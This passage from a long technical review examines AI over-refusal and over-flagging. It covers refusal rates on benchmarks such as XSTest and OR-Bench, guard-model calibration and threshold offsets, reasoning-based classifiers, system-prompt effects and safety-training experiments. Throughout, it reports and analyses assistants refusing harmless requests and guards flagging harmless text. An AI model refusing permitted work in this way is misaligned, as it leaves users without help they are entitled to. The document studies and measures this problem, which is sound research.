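The models still refused harmful prompts. Haiku 4.5 refused 98% of those in both StrongREJECT and HarmBench, but only 1.6% of XSTest's safe prompts. Most of the false positives that XSTest exposed in 2023 were therefore avoidable. It is less clear how far the improvement extends, because Haiku still refused a third of OR-Bench's hard set and nearly half of FalseReject, a newer set that also serves as training data. XSTest has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their models on its prompts or on similar ones.

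The choice of benign prompts can also determine whether a model appears to over-refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 19.3% of the benign prompts in OR-Bench's hard set but only 0.4% of those in XSTest. It failed to refuse 2.6% of the harmful prompts in StrongREJECT, so it appears to err more toward refusal when compared using OR-Bench and more toward compliance when compared using XSTest.

### An audit of both errors

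Al Hasan and Biswas measured over-refusal and harmful compliance together in a May 2026 audit of 21 open-weight models, most of them from 2023 or 2024. The audit used OR-Bench, XSTest, ToxiGen and BOLD, a set of harmless prompts based on Wikipedia, and collected over seven million replies. Two of the tested models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, also served as judges and classified the replies.

The table shows some of the results on OR-Bench, as judged by Llama-3.3-70B.

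| Model | Benign prompts refused | Toxic prompts with unsafe output |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The two rates had a correlation of −0.03 across all the models, and Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate is essentially unrelated to its vulnerability to harmful requests. But this result depends heavily on Airavata, an Indian model with very high rates of both errors. Recalculating from the published OR-Bench rates gives −0.02 with Airavata and −0.38 without it. (The paper lists rates for 22 models but gives the total as 21.) With so few models, a correlation of −0.38 could be due to chance, but it is also consistent with a moderate tradeoff.

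Even a true correlation of zero across models wouldn't rule out a tradeoff between the two errors when a single model's threshold moves. If models differ widely in d', some will make more of both errors than others, which can hide that tradeoff.

Individual models are more informative. Qwen2.5-32B made almost no errors of either kind, so a model can refuse or safely handle OR-Bench's toxic prompts without refusing many of its benign ones. Meta's changes between Llama-3-8B and its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, which is the same size, cut the refusal rate on benign prompts by two thirds, while unsafe output rose by only 0.2 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Refusal rates among the Llama models in the table range from 11.1% to 0.3%, which weakens the paper's claim that refusal behaviour is stable within model families.

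Most models refused few of BOLD's ordinary prompts. Llama-2-7B refused 8.9%, Llama-3.1-8B 0.5% and the Qwen2.5 models almost none. Refusals can still be more common for prompts about some groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of ToxiGen's benign prompts about Jewish people, compared with 9% of all ToxiGen's benign prompts. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who said only that they were proud to be Jewish.

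The audit's XSTest rates appear too low. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, so every over-refusal rate should be a multiple of 0.4%, but the published rates are multiples of 1/450, which suggests that the researchers divided by all 450 prompts. If so, Llama-2-7B's over-refusal rate should be 17.6% instead of 9.8%, and DeepSeek-R1-7B's harmful-compliance rate should be 28% instead of 12.4%.

The two judges agreed closely on the models' over-refusal rates (correlation 0.99) but much less on their harmful-compliance rates (0.36). For Llama-3.1-8B on ToxiGen, one judge labelled 0.11% of replies to toxic prompts unsafe and the other labelled 1.12% unsafe. Most disagreements were about replies that gave indirect help or included a disclaimer. Refusals usually follow a recognisable form, but judging whether a reply is unsafe requires deciding how much help is too much.

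Al Hasan and Biswas had one author check 50 disagreements between the two judges, Llama and Qwen, to see which was better. The author agreed with Llama in 47 cases and with Qwen in 41. The two counts total more than 50, so the judges can't have disagreed in every case, and the check doesn't show which is better. Comparisons between a model's two error rates are therefore less reliable than its over-refusal rate alone.

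### Disputed labels

Even when judges agree that an assistant refused a prompt, the refusal is an over-refusal only if the prompt is harmless. Zhang and colleagues had 20 volunteers rate a 10% sample of several test sets, including about 130 of the supposedly benign prompts in OR-Bench's hard set. Most raters called about 51% of those prompts toxic. Nearly all objected to a question about expressing controversial opinions online while avoiding detection, and they split evenly on a question about making a convincing replica of a university degree as a prop.

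Suppose that a share η of a benchmark's "benign" prompts are really harmful, and that a model refuses a share F of the truly benign prompts and a share R of the harmful ones. Its measured false-positive rate is then

M = (1 − η)F + ηR

With η at 51%, a model that agreed with the raters on every prompt would have a measured over-refusal rate of 51%, while a model that answered everything would have a rate of zero, the best possible score. Mislabelling half the benign set would also cut the measured d' from 3.3 to 1.6 for a model that refuses 95% of harmful prompts and 5% of benign ones.

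The same volunteers also judged whether five models had refused, which makes it possible to estimate the correction. The table compares refusals of all OR-Bench prompts labelled benign with refusals of those that most raters also considered benign. The figures are approximate because the first column averages the raters' individual verdicts.

| Model | Refused, all "benign" prompts | Refused, prompts most raters called benign |
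|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 76% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58% | 27% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 41% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 11% |
| Mistral-7B | 18% | 2% |

The correction more than halves Llama's rate but reduces Gemma's only slightly, so no fixed reduction would work for every model. For the current models, only a range can be calculated. If the raters were right about half of the prompts, the true rate on the hard set could be anywhere from zero to 67% for Haiku 4.5, which measured 32.8%, and from zero to 13% for Opus 5, which measured 6.2%.

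However, the raters may have been wrong. Zhang and colleagues asked whether each prompt was toxic, and someone can find a question toxic and still think an assistant should answer it. The raters also split fairly evenly on about a third of the OR-Bench prompts, with 40% to 60% calling the prompt toxic. If the raters' majority view were the correct standard, even Haiku would be answering at least a third of the prompts it should refuse. A model's score on the hard set therefore depends heavily on how closely its policy matches that of the people or models who labelled the prompts.

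XSTest has much less of this problem. On average, 17% of raters called each of its safe prompts toxic, and no prompt in the sample was called toxic by more than 60%.

### Conversations and paraphrases

Single prompts can't test whether an assistant keeps track of the context that makes a request harmless. Yuan and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios, each with 20 requests that are safe within the scenario but often unsafe outside it. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partially refused 3.9% of the researchers' harmless single prompts. In the scenarios, it fully complied with 70% of the first five requests but 56% of all 20, which implies about 51% of the last 15.

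The test's design may explain part of this decline. After the first turn, the models received only the new request and their own last four replies, without the description of the scenario. One scenario, set in a magical world, includes a question about suffocating someone without detection. A model that can no longer see the setting has good reason to refuse it. Yuan and colleagues suggest that refusals accumulate because each unexpected reply becomes part of the context for the next. Their results show that assistants can lose track of a harmless context, but probably overstate how often this happens when the whole conversation stays visible.

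Paraphrasing a prompt can show whether a refusal depends on what the user asks or how they ask it. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) reworded 2,000 prompts from existing over-refusal sets five ways each. They kept prompts that three existing classifiers together rated as moderately risky, and found that models accepted some prompts but refused close paraphrases of them. If two prompts have the same meaning, at least one of those decisions is wrong, and overlap between harmful and harmless requests can't explain the inconsistency.

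It is hard to say how often models refuse a prompt but accept a close paraphrase of it. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but Anonto and colleagues classed 41% of Mistral's refusals as seriously inconsistent, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. Their index compares each refused prompt with the five most similar accepted ones, and it rises as their wording differs more. A high value could therefore mean that the model accepted no close paraphrase, which would make the refusal less inconsistent.

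They also detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "can't" and "sorry", which can overcount or undercount them. In Jordan's data, a similar search gave a refusal rate of 33% for GPT-5 mini, while the judges found 21%, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered. For Opus 5, the search gave 7% and the judges found 11.5%.

Even identical prompts don't always get the same response from the same model. Jordan took benign prompts that a model had refused and sent each one four more times. Depending on the model, between 2% and 15% of the prompts got a mixture of refusals and answers. These percentages depend heavily on how replies that the judges disagreed about are counted.

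### Changes in discrimination and in threshold

If a new model refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessor, its d' may have risen or its threshold may have moved. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two possibilities for AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. It uses 263 pairs of tasks, in which one task is sound and the other has a flaw that should make the agent stop, such as a missing detail or contradictory instructions. The flaws are mostly unrelated to harmful requests, but an agent that stops unnecessarily makes the same kind of error as an assistant that over-refuses.

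Stopping on a flawed task counts as a hit and stopping on a sound one as a false alarm, so a positive c means the agent leans towards acting. All 17 models tested had a positive c, though Claude Opus 4.7's was close to zero. The error rates in the table follow from d' and c.

| Models compared | d' | c | Stops on sound tasks | Fails to stop on flawed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 → V4 Pro | 1.27 → 1.32 | 0.49 → 0.76 | 13% → 8% | 44% → 54% |
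| Claude Haiku 4.5 → Sonnet 4.6 | 1.46 → 1.63 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 15% → 13% | 33% → 30% |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | 1.37 → 1.78 | 0.13 → 0.47 | 21% → 9% | 29% → 34% |
| Gemini 3 Flash → 3.1 Pro | 1.49 → 2.06 | 0.85 → 0.56 | 6% → 6% | 54% → 32% |

DeepSeek's newer model makes fewer unnecessary stops, almost entirely because its threshold moved. Liu and colleagues think training that rewards action could cause this shift. Sonnet has a higher d' than Haiku and the same c, but the difference in d' is within the margin of error and the models differ in size. OpenAI's newer model is better at telling flawed tasks from sound ones and more inclined to act. Without the gain in d', the same shift in c would have made it fail to stop on about 41% of flawed tasks instead of 34%.

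A benchmark made up only of sound tasks would show DeepSeek and OpenAI both improving, and Google's two models performing equally well. It would not show that failures to flag unsound tasks rose for DeepSeek and fell sharply for Google.

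## Calibration studies and attempts to move the threshold after training

A deployer who can't retrain a model can still change its instructions or the rule that turns its scores into verdicts. Changing the rule works best when the scores are calibrated, meaning that the model's confidence matches how often it is right.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a classifier's confidence is from its accuracy. Researchers group the classifier's verdicts into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more verdicts.

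| Average confidence | Verdicts | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 500 | 85% | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 10, or 9 percentage points. Confidence is higher than accuracy in every bin, so this classifier is overconfident.

Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show which kind of error a classifier makes. Suppose a classifier judges 500 harmful and 500 harmless texts, always with 90% confidence, and gets 900 right. Its ECE is zero whether the 100 errors are all false flags (a false positive rate of 20% and no harmful texts missed) or all misses (a false positive rate of zero and 20% of harmful texts missed).

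Hu therefore calculated ECE separately for harmful and harmless items. The last two columns of the table concern a correction called temperature scaling.

| Model | ECE, all items | ECE, harmful | ECE, harmless | Best temperature | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 5.9 | 0.04 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 2.7 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 6.2 | 0.04 |
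| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 8.1 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 5.7 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 9.0 | 0.12 |

Llama's calibration error (ECE) is 3 points on harmful items and 73 on harmless ones, but this difference mostly reflects its error rates. It is right on 92% of harmful items and 15% of harmless ones, and its overall accuracy and ECE imply an average confidence of about 90%. If its confidence were 90% on both kinds of item, the gaps between confidence and accuracy would be about 2 and 75 points, close to the measured values.

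All six models are overconfident, including OLMo and Qwen2.5-7B, which miss harmful items more often than they flag harmless ones. Overconfidence is therefore a different problem from over-flagging. Overall ECE is a poor basis for choosing a model, since OLMo has one of the two lowest values but misses more than half of the harmful items.

A model's ECE can also change between datasets even when its confidence barely changes. In their study of implicit hate speech, Zhang and colleagues measured three early chat models' confidence by asking for a percentage, checking how often repeated answers agreed, and reading the probabilities of the answer words. Each method's scores clustered in a range that stayed the same however difficult the dataset was, so ECE depended mainly on whether accuracy happened to fall near that range. Llama-2-7b stated cautious percentages, which had an ECE of 0.08 on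 a hard dataset and 0.18 on the much easier ToxiGen. Its repeated answers usually agreed, and confidence measured by that agreement had an ECE of 0.17 on the hard dataset and 0.03 on ToxiGen.

### Temperatures and offsets

Let z be the log-odds that a classifier assigns to flagging a text, ln(P(flag)/P(don't flag)). At the default probability threshold of one half, the classifier flags the text when z is above zero.

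Temperature scaling divides z by a constant T, so the new probability of flagging is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

Dividing the log-odds z by a temperature T above 1 pulls every probability towards 50%. It changes neither the sign of z nor the order of the texts from least to most suspicious, so every verdict stays the same. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and measured expected calibration error (ECE) on the other half, over 20 random splits. ECE fell by a factor of between 2.8 and 6.0. With Llama's temperature of 9, the confidence of a 99% flag drops to 62%. Llama still flags 85% of harmless items, but with confidence closer to its 54% accuracy.

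An offset subtracts a constant b from z instead. The classifier then flags a text only when z is above b, so it no longer flags texts with z between 0 and b. If half of the training texts were harmful but only 1% of the texts in use are, the correct offset is 4.6. This lowers a score of 95% to 16%, so the classifier no longer flags the text.

Temperature scaling changes verdicts when the threshold isn't one half. An operator who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false flag would set the threshold at 10%. For Gemma, a calibrated probability of 10% corresponds to a raw probability of about one in 800,000, so applying the 10% threshold to raw scores would let through many texts that have more than a 10% chance of being harmful. The operator should therefore fit a temperature before setting the threshold this way. Because half of Hu's items are harmful, the operator would also need an offset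 for the lower base rate in real traffic.

### Corrections for guard models

Guard models are often miscalibrated too. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guards on twelve benchmarks in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. Average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14% to 29% for guards judging prompts and from 11% to 28% for guards judging responses. All the guards were overconfident except the two Aegis guards and MD-Judge. Guards such as Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence.

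Calibration was much worse on jailbreak prompts. For the six guards that can judge prompts, average expected calibration error (ECE) was 21% on the ordinary benchmarks and 51% on the adversarial one. For responses, it was about the same on both (21% and 20%). The adversarial prompts are disguised harmful requests, so the confident errors on them are presumably misses, which are a serious weakness but not evidence of over-flagging.

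Liu and colleagues tried three corrections that don't require retraining. Temperature scaling lowered expected calibration error on responses for eight of the nine guards, but the average fell only from 21.3% to 19.8%. Hu got much larger gains by fitting each temperature on the same mix of items used to test it. Liu and colleagues fitted theirs on XSTest and applied them everywhere. A deployer should probably fit the temperature on labelled examples from its own traffic.

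The second correction, contextual calibration, is an offset that needs no labelled examples. It runs the guard on a blank input and divides the guard's probabilities for each text by its probabilities for the blank. The guard then flags any text it scores as more likely to be unsafe than the blank. This moves the threshold from 50% to a value that varies widely between guards.

| Guard | New threshold |
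|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 10% |
| Llama Guard | 25% |
| Aegis (permissive) | 47% |
| Aegis (defensive) | 71% |

Contextual calibration lowered average ECE on prompts for every guard except WildGuard, and Liu and colleagues call it impressively effective for prompts. But the average is misleading because two of the seven prompt sets contain only harmful prompts, where flagging more can only reduce errors. For Llama Guard 2, ECE fell from 30% to 15% on HarmBench's harmful prompts but rose from 14% to 39% on OpenAI's moderation set, where 69% of prompts are safe. False flags probably caused the rise. This correction could make over-flagging much worse on real traffic, where most messages are harmless, for a guard that gives blank text a low score.

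Batch calibration, the third method, compares each text's score with the average for its batch. The guard then flags any text that scores as more harmful than average, even if every text in the batch is harmful or every text is harmless. On HarmBench's harmful prompts, the method raised WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) from 6% to 31%.

Some false positives occur because a guard judges the wrong text, and no single offset would fix these. Liu and colleagues gave three Llama Guard models blank responses to 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts and asked whether each response was safe. A blank response can't be harmful, but Llama Guard 3 gave it an average 84% probability of being unsafe when the prompt was unsafe, and 37% when the prompt was safe. Such a guard may also flag an assistant's harmless reply to a harmful request.

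### Preference training and overconfidence

Training on human preferences may be one source of overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reviews evidence that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and RLHF worsen calibration even when accuracy improves.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute the poor calibration of aligned models to "preference collapse". A model trained on pairs of replies comes to favour the preferred reply more strongly than people do. This carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is right. Further fine-tuning on questions with known answers reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 14–20% to 2–7%.

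*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test because it trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on identical data using different methods. Supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation (DPO) made calibration worse. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model.

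The mathematics of DPO shows why this can happen. Suppose that, for some kind of text, "harmful" is the preferred label a share q of the time and "harmless" is preferred otherwise. Supervised fine-tuning has its lowest loss when the model gives "harmful" a probability of q. DPO has its lowest loss when training has raised the log-odds of "harmful" by

ln(q/(1 − q)) / β

where β is a setting that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. *Know When You're Wrong* used a β of 0.05, which makes the change in log-odds 20 times as large as ln(q/(1 − q)). If q is 70%, a model that began undecided would end up more than 99.9999% confident. Real training usually stops well before that point, but it pushes in that direction.

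In this idealised case, the model still picks the right label for each kind of text, but its log-odds are 20 times too large. A temperature of 20 would correct them without changing any verdict. Preference training can therefore make a model overconfident without making it over-flag. These studies mostly used general questions and didn't measure whether preference training produced more false flags or more misses.

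### Reasoning and the strict threshold

Moving a threshold works only if a classifier's scores vary between texts, and reasoning before the verdict can remove most of that variation. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a safety classifier and compared its verdicts with and without written reasoning. They then adjusted the threshold for each to keep the false positive rate at or below 1%.

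| | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the default threshold | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| Recall at an FPR of 1% | 13.8% | 40.0% |

At the default threshold, the reasoning version had a false positive rate of 15% and a recall of 77%. On the stream of 100,000 messages, of which 1% are harmful, that means about 15,100 false flags. Holding the false positive rate at 1% would cut these to 990, but the classifier would then catch only 138 of the 1,000 harmful messages, compared with 400 for the version without reasoning.

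Reasoning reduces recall at strict thresholds because it pushes scores towards zero and one. Chegini and colleagues stopped the reasoning after each word or part of a word and read the score. One harmless prompt asked for a script for a short video about making money with AI tools. The classifier initially gave it a 9% probability of being unsafe, but this rose to 99% as the reasoning turned to scams and vulnerable people. On average, scores for false positives climbed steadily as the model reasoned. Once a false positive has a score as high as the clearest true positives, no threshold can separate them.

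Fine-tuning, as well as reasoning, contributed to the large gap in the table. In a longer version of the paper, Chegini and colleagues report how fine-tuning changed each figure. Those changes imply that the original Llama-3-8B had a recall of about 30% with reasoning and 32% without it at the same 1% FPR. Fine-tuning lowered recall with reasoning and raised it without reasoning. The training data, which included written reasoning, may therefore have caused much of the gap.

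*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found the same problem in another guard, which had 99.8% of its scores at zero or one and kept only about a tenth of its recall at a false positive rate of 1%. A guard that gave only a label had an expected calibration error of 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling. It was about as accurate as the other guard on responses but did somewhat worse on prompts, mainly those with images.

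Chegini and colleagues also told reasoning models to flag a text only if they were at least a certain percentage sure. On ToxicChat, a 90% requirement raised the recall of one model, QwQ-32B, from 21.5% to 40.1% at an FPR of 1%. Overall, though, models did better at that FPR without reasoning. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning worked well for detecting false statements, but Chegini and colleagues don't report testing this on safety tasks.

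### Sending uncertain cases to people

A deployer can use a classifier's confidence to decide which verdicts people should check. Hu measured how many errors remain among the automated verdicts when people review the least confident ones.

| Model | Error rate, all verdicts | Error rate, most confident 80% | Error rate, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 14% | 7% | 4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17% | 13% | 8% |
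| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 14% | 8% |
| Mistral-7B | 26% | 21% | 12% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32% | 29% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 43% | 33% |

Reviewing the less confident half of a model's verdicts helps every model more than reviewing a random half would, but it helps least with the models that make the most errors. A third of Llama's most confident verdicts are wrong, so reviewers would never see many of its errors. Temperature scaling can't improve these figures because it doesn't change how the verdicts rank by confidence.

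Confidence scores can be well calibrated and still be bad at picking out errors. Hu also asked each model to state its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. For all six models, these scores had a lower ECE than the token probabilities but were worse at ranking errors. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Mixtral's stated percentages distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, while its token probabilities were clearly better than chance. Chegini and colleagues found that thresholds on QwQ-32B's stated confidence often gave a recall of zero at an FPR of 1%. A deployer who can read token probabilities should generally use them to choose cases for review.

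If the aim is to reduce false positives, reviewing every flag may take less work than reviewing the least confident half of all verdicts. Gemma would flag about 27,900 of the 100,000 messages in the stream, while half of all verdicts is 50,000. Accurate reviewers would remove every false flag, but the 75 harmful messages that Gemma missed would still get through.

### Instructions that change an assistant's threshold

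An assistant that refuses a request doesn't usually provide a score that a deployer can adjust, but the deployer can write a system prompt instead. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested what this changes. They wrote prompts in eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each family had vague prompts, explicit prompts, and explicit prompts with a rule for uncertain cases, with three wordings of each. They gave the resulting 72 prompts to 13 models while keeping the users' requests the same.

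They measured effects with partial η², the share of the variation not explained by other factors that a given factor accounts for.

| Factor | Effect on criterion (c) | Effect on discriminability (d') |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt family | 0.286 | 0.080 |
| Prompt clarity | 0.188 | 0.014 |
| Choice of model | 0.942 | 0.914 |

The system prompt mainly changed how readily models refused, not how well they distinguished safe from unsafe requests (d'). All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering. More explicit prompts produced more refusals on average, without a statistically significant change in d'.

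The effect was modest in absolute terms. On average, c was 0.55 under the answering prompts and 0.30 under the refusal prompts. At the average d' of about 2.4, that difference corresponds to an increase in refusals from about 4% to 7% of safe requests and from about 74% to 81% of unsafe ones. Average c was positive for every prompt family, so by this measure even models told to prioritise refusal were biased against refusing, though the measure counts clarifying questions as non-refusals.

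The choice of model mattered far more than the prompt. Among the ten open models, which received 850 requests each, average d' ranged from about 1 to 3. The three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received only 28 to 30 requests each because of cost. Gupta and Tanwisuth repeated the analysis on 28 requests that all 13 models had received, and again found that prompt family had a larger effect on c (0.215) than on d' (0.060). Only 20 of those requests were safe, so one more refusal of a safe request raises a model's FPR under a given prompt by five percentage points. The experiment is good evidence about the effect of prompts in general but weak evidence about how often these three models over-refuse.

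The labels are another weakness. Llama-3.1-8B initially labeled each reply as a refusal or not, without seeing the request. A human rater agreed with the final labels on only 69% of 105 replies from the frontier models, and most disagreements involved offers of safe help.

System prompts can also steer a model towards responses other than answering or refusing. Prompts asking for safe help increased the share of replies offering a safe alternative from 2.8% to 6.8%, and prompts asking for clarification increased clarifying questions from 32% to 47%. A safe alternative may be useful for an ambiguous request, but an unnecessary question wastes an honest user's time.

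### Models' predictions of their own refusals

If assistants could predict which requests they would refuse, a deployer could send the doubtful ones elsewhere. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse each of 300 requests and two paraphrases of each, then gave them the same requests in a new conversation. The requests ranged from clearly safe to clearly harmful.

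The models predicted their refusals well overall. Their d', which measures how well predictions separate the requests a model went on to refuse from those it answered, was between 2.4 and 3.5. A deployer would most need reliable predictions for borderline requests, which a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, but d' for these requests fell to between 0.5 and 2.1.

Two of the models predicted more refusals than they made. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly predicted a refusal 60 times and an answer three times. Llama 3.1 405B had a c of −0.86, and it correctly predicted its behavior on only 69% of the requests that it nearly always answered. A deployer who used these models' predictions as a filter would block harmless requests that the models would have answered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 leaned slightly toward predicting too few refusals.

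Sending uncertain cases elsewhere worked only for models whose confidence was informative about their accuracy. Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence for 85% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were correct. Llama was correct on 76.3% of its highest-confidence predictions, lower than its overall accuracy of 80.0%.

The results also depend on how Gondil counted partial refusals. Counting only full refusals lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 89% to 57%. More importantly, the test measures whether a model can predict its refusals, not whether those refusals are justified. For example, a model would score perfectly if it always refused to explain how to kill a Python process and always predicted that it would refuse.

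### What a deployer can correct

A deployer who can see a classifier's scores can correct the part of over-flagging caused by a badly placed threshold, and may need few labels to do so. If about 1% of messages are harmful, almost any random sample of traffic is mostly harmless. To get a false positive rate of about 10%, the deployer can set the threshold so that just under 11% of the sample scores above it. This won't work if nearly all scores are zero or one, or if the provider hides the scores, as OpenAI does for gpt-5.4-mini.

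The classifier then misses more harmful messages, and how many more depends on its d'. The next table shows the approximate miss rates of four models from Hu's test if an offset brought each model's FPR to 10%, assuming bell curves of equal width.

| Model | FPR now | Misses now | Misses at an FPR of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 22% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 41% |
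| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 81% |

An offset is a reasonable remedy for Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma, but it would leave Llama nearly useless. A deployer can sometimes raise d' without retraining by changing the question. For example, Llama improved greatly on three test sets when Hu swapped the answer letters. Switching to a better model raises d' more dependably.

A single offset also does not correct bias towards particular words or topics, such as Claude Haiku's bias towards comments containing "you". A deployer who can identify a text's topic could set a separate threshold for topics that a guard over-flags, as Llama Guard 4 does with financial advice.

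Checking a text more often also makes a classifier more likely to block it wrongly, because a single score above the threshold is enough. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* tested its label-only guard on answers as they were being written, checking after every sentence. At a threshold of 0.5, the guard interrupted 95% of harmful answers, but also 28.5% of harmless ones. A deployer who checks every sentence should therefore set the threshold using the false positive rate for whole answers, which will be higher than the rate for single sentences.

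## Experiments that change the safety training data

Unlike deployers, developers can train versions of a model that differ only in their safety data. Any difference in the versions' errors that is too large to be chance must come from that data. Training experiments are therefore the best available test of whether safety training causes over-flagging. Their main weakness is that nearly all count an assistant's refusals rather than its judgments of other people's texts.

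### The amount of safety data

Meta ran an early experiment of this kind while developing Llama 2, released in July 2023. It trained six versions of the model on the same roughly 900,000 helpfulness examples and gave each a different share of about 100,000 safety examples, from none to all. More safety data made replies to risky prompts much safer, as scored by Meta's own reward model, and the average helpfulness score stayed the same.

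False refusals rose with the amount of safety data, though they stayed rare on ordinary prompts. With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused about 0.05% of the prompts in Meta's helpfulness tests. It refused a far larger share of 210 harmless prompts that Meta had chosen because they looked dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. Average helpfulness did not reveal this problem because few of the ordinary prompts resembled harmful ones.

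Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, found that a few hundred safety examples, or 3% of the fine-tuning data, were enough to make a model like LLaMA substantially safer without making it much less capable. With too many safety examples, the model began to refuse safe prompts that superficially resembled unsafe ones, even though the largest set they tested had only 2,000.

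These experiments are good evidence that safety data causes false refusals. They don't show whether the false refusals are avoidable, because both explanations predict the same pattern. If harmful and harmless requests overlap, extra safety data could lower the model's threshold for refusing, which raises both correct and false refusals. If the data teaches a crude rule about dangerous words, more of it will strengthen the rule. To tell the explanations apart, an experiment has to change what the safety data contains, not just the amount.

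### How refusal spreads to similar prompts

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* gives a mathematical account of why false refusals rise along with correct ones. It starts from a general result about how training on one example changes a model's response to another.

Suppose that s(x) is the log-odds that a model refuses prompt x. Training it to refuse x adjusts each of the model's parameters (the numbers it learns) in whichever direction raises s(x). The parameters that affect s(x) most change most. But the same parameters also affect the model's response to every other prompt, so for another prompt x′ the score changes by roughly

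Δs(x′) ≈ η(1 − p(x)) K(x′, x)

where η is the size of the training step and p(x) is the model's current probability of refusing x. The last term, K(x′, x), is the similarity between the two prompts. To calculate it, take each parameter, multiply its effect on s(x′) by its effect on s(x), and add up the results. K is large when the two scores depend on the same parameters in the same way, and near zero when they depend on different ones.

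Suppose a model initially has a 2% chance of refusing a harmful prompt and the same chance of refusing a harmless lookalike. Training raises the harmful prompt's refusal probability to 95%, which increases its log-odds by about 7. If the lookalike's log-odds rise half as much, its refusal probability reaches 38%. If they rise a fifth as much, it reaches 7%.

(This is a simplified version with a single refusal score. The paper's equation covers every possible first token of the reply, a token being a word or piece of a word, so its K is a matrix. The paper reports the overall size of that matrix relative to K(x′, x′), and considers only the first token because earlier work found that it largely determines whether the reply is safe.)

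To test the account, the researchers fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 toxic prompts with refusals. The two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, then gave safe replies to more than 90% of harmful prompts, but all three models refused more than 20% of XSTest's safe prompts. Refusals of harmful and safe prompts rose together during training. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability of refusing an ordinary question about how hurricanes form temporarily reached about 10%.

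The measured similarity between toxic prompts and harmless lookalikes was high from the start and changed little during training. The account depends on this similarity persisting, because if training on refusals doesn't teach the model to separate the two groups, it will keep applying what it learns about one to the other.

The similarity measurements are weaker evidence than the refusal rates. They come from only 25 prompts of each kind, and the size of a matrix shows how strongly one prompt influences another but not the direction of that influence. Lookalikes were also more similar to ordinary prompts than ordinary prompts were to each other, so training on 20,000 ordinary answers should have pulled lookalikes towards being answered. The measurements can't show how that pull compares with the pull towards refusal.

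### Separating lookalikes before safety training

If similarity causes the spillover, reducing that similarity before safety training should reduce false refusals. The paper's remedy is to add a short stage of contrastive training, which teaches a model to represent two groups of examples differently. The researchers used 250 safe prompts from XSTest and 500 toxic prompts from another collection. They adjusted roughly the first half of the model's layers to make activations more similar for prompts in the same group and less similar for prompts in different groups. Pairs that were hardest to separate got the most weight. This stage took less than a minute, and the safety training that followed was unchanged.

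The next table compares models with and without the extra stage. It leaves out XSTest because the contrastive stage trained on its safe prompts.

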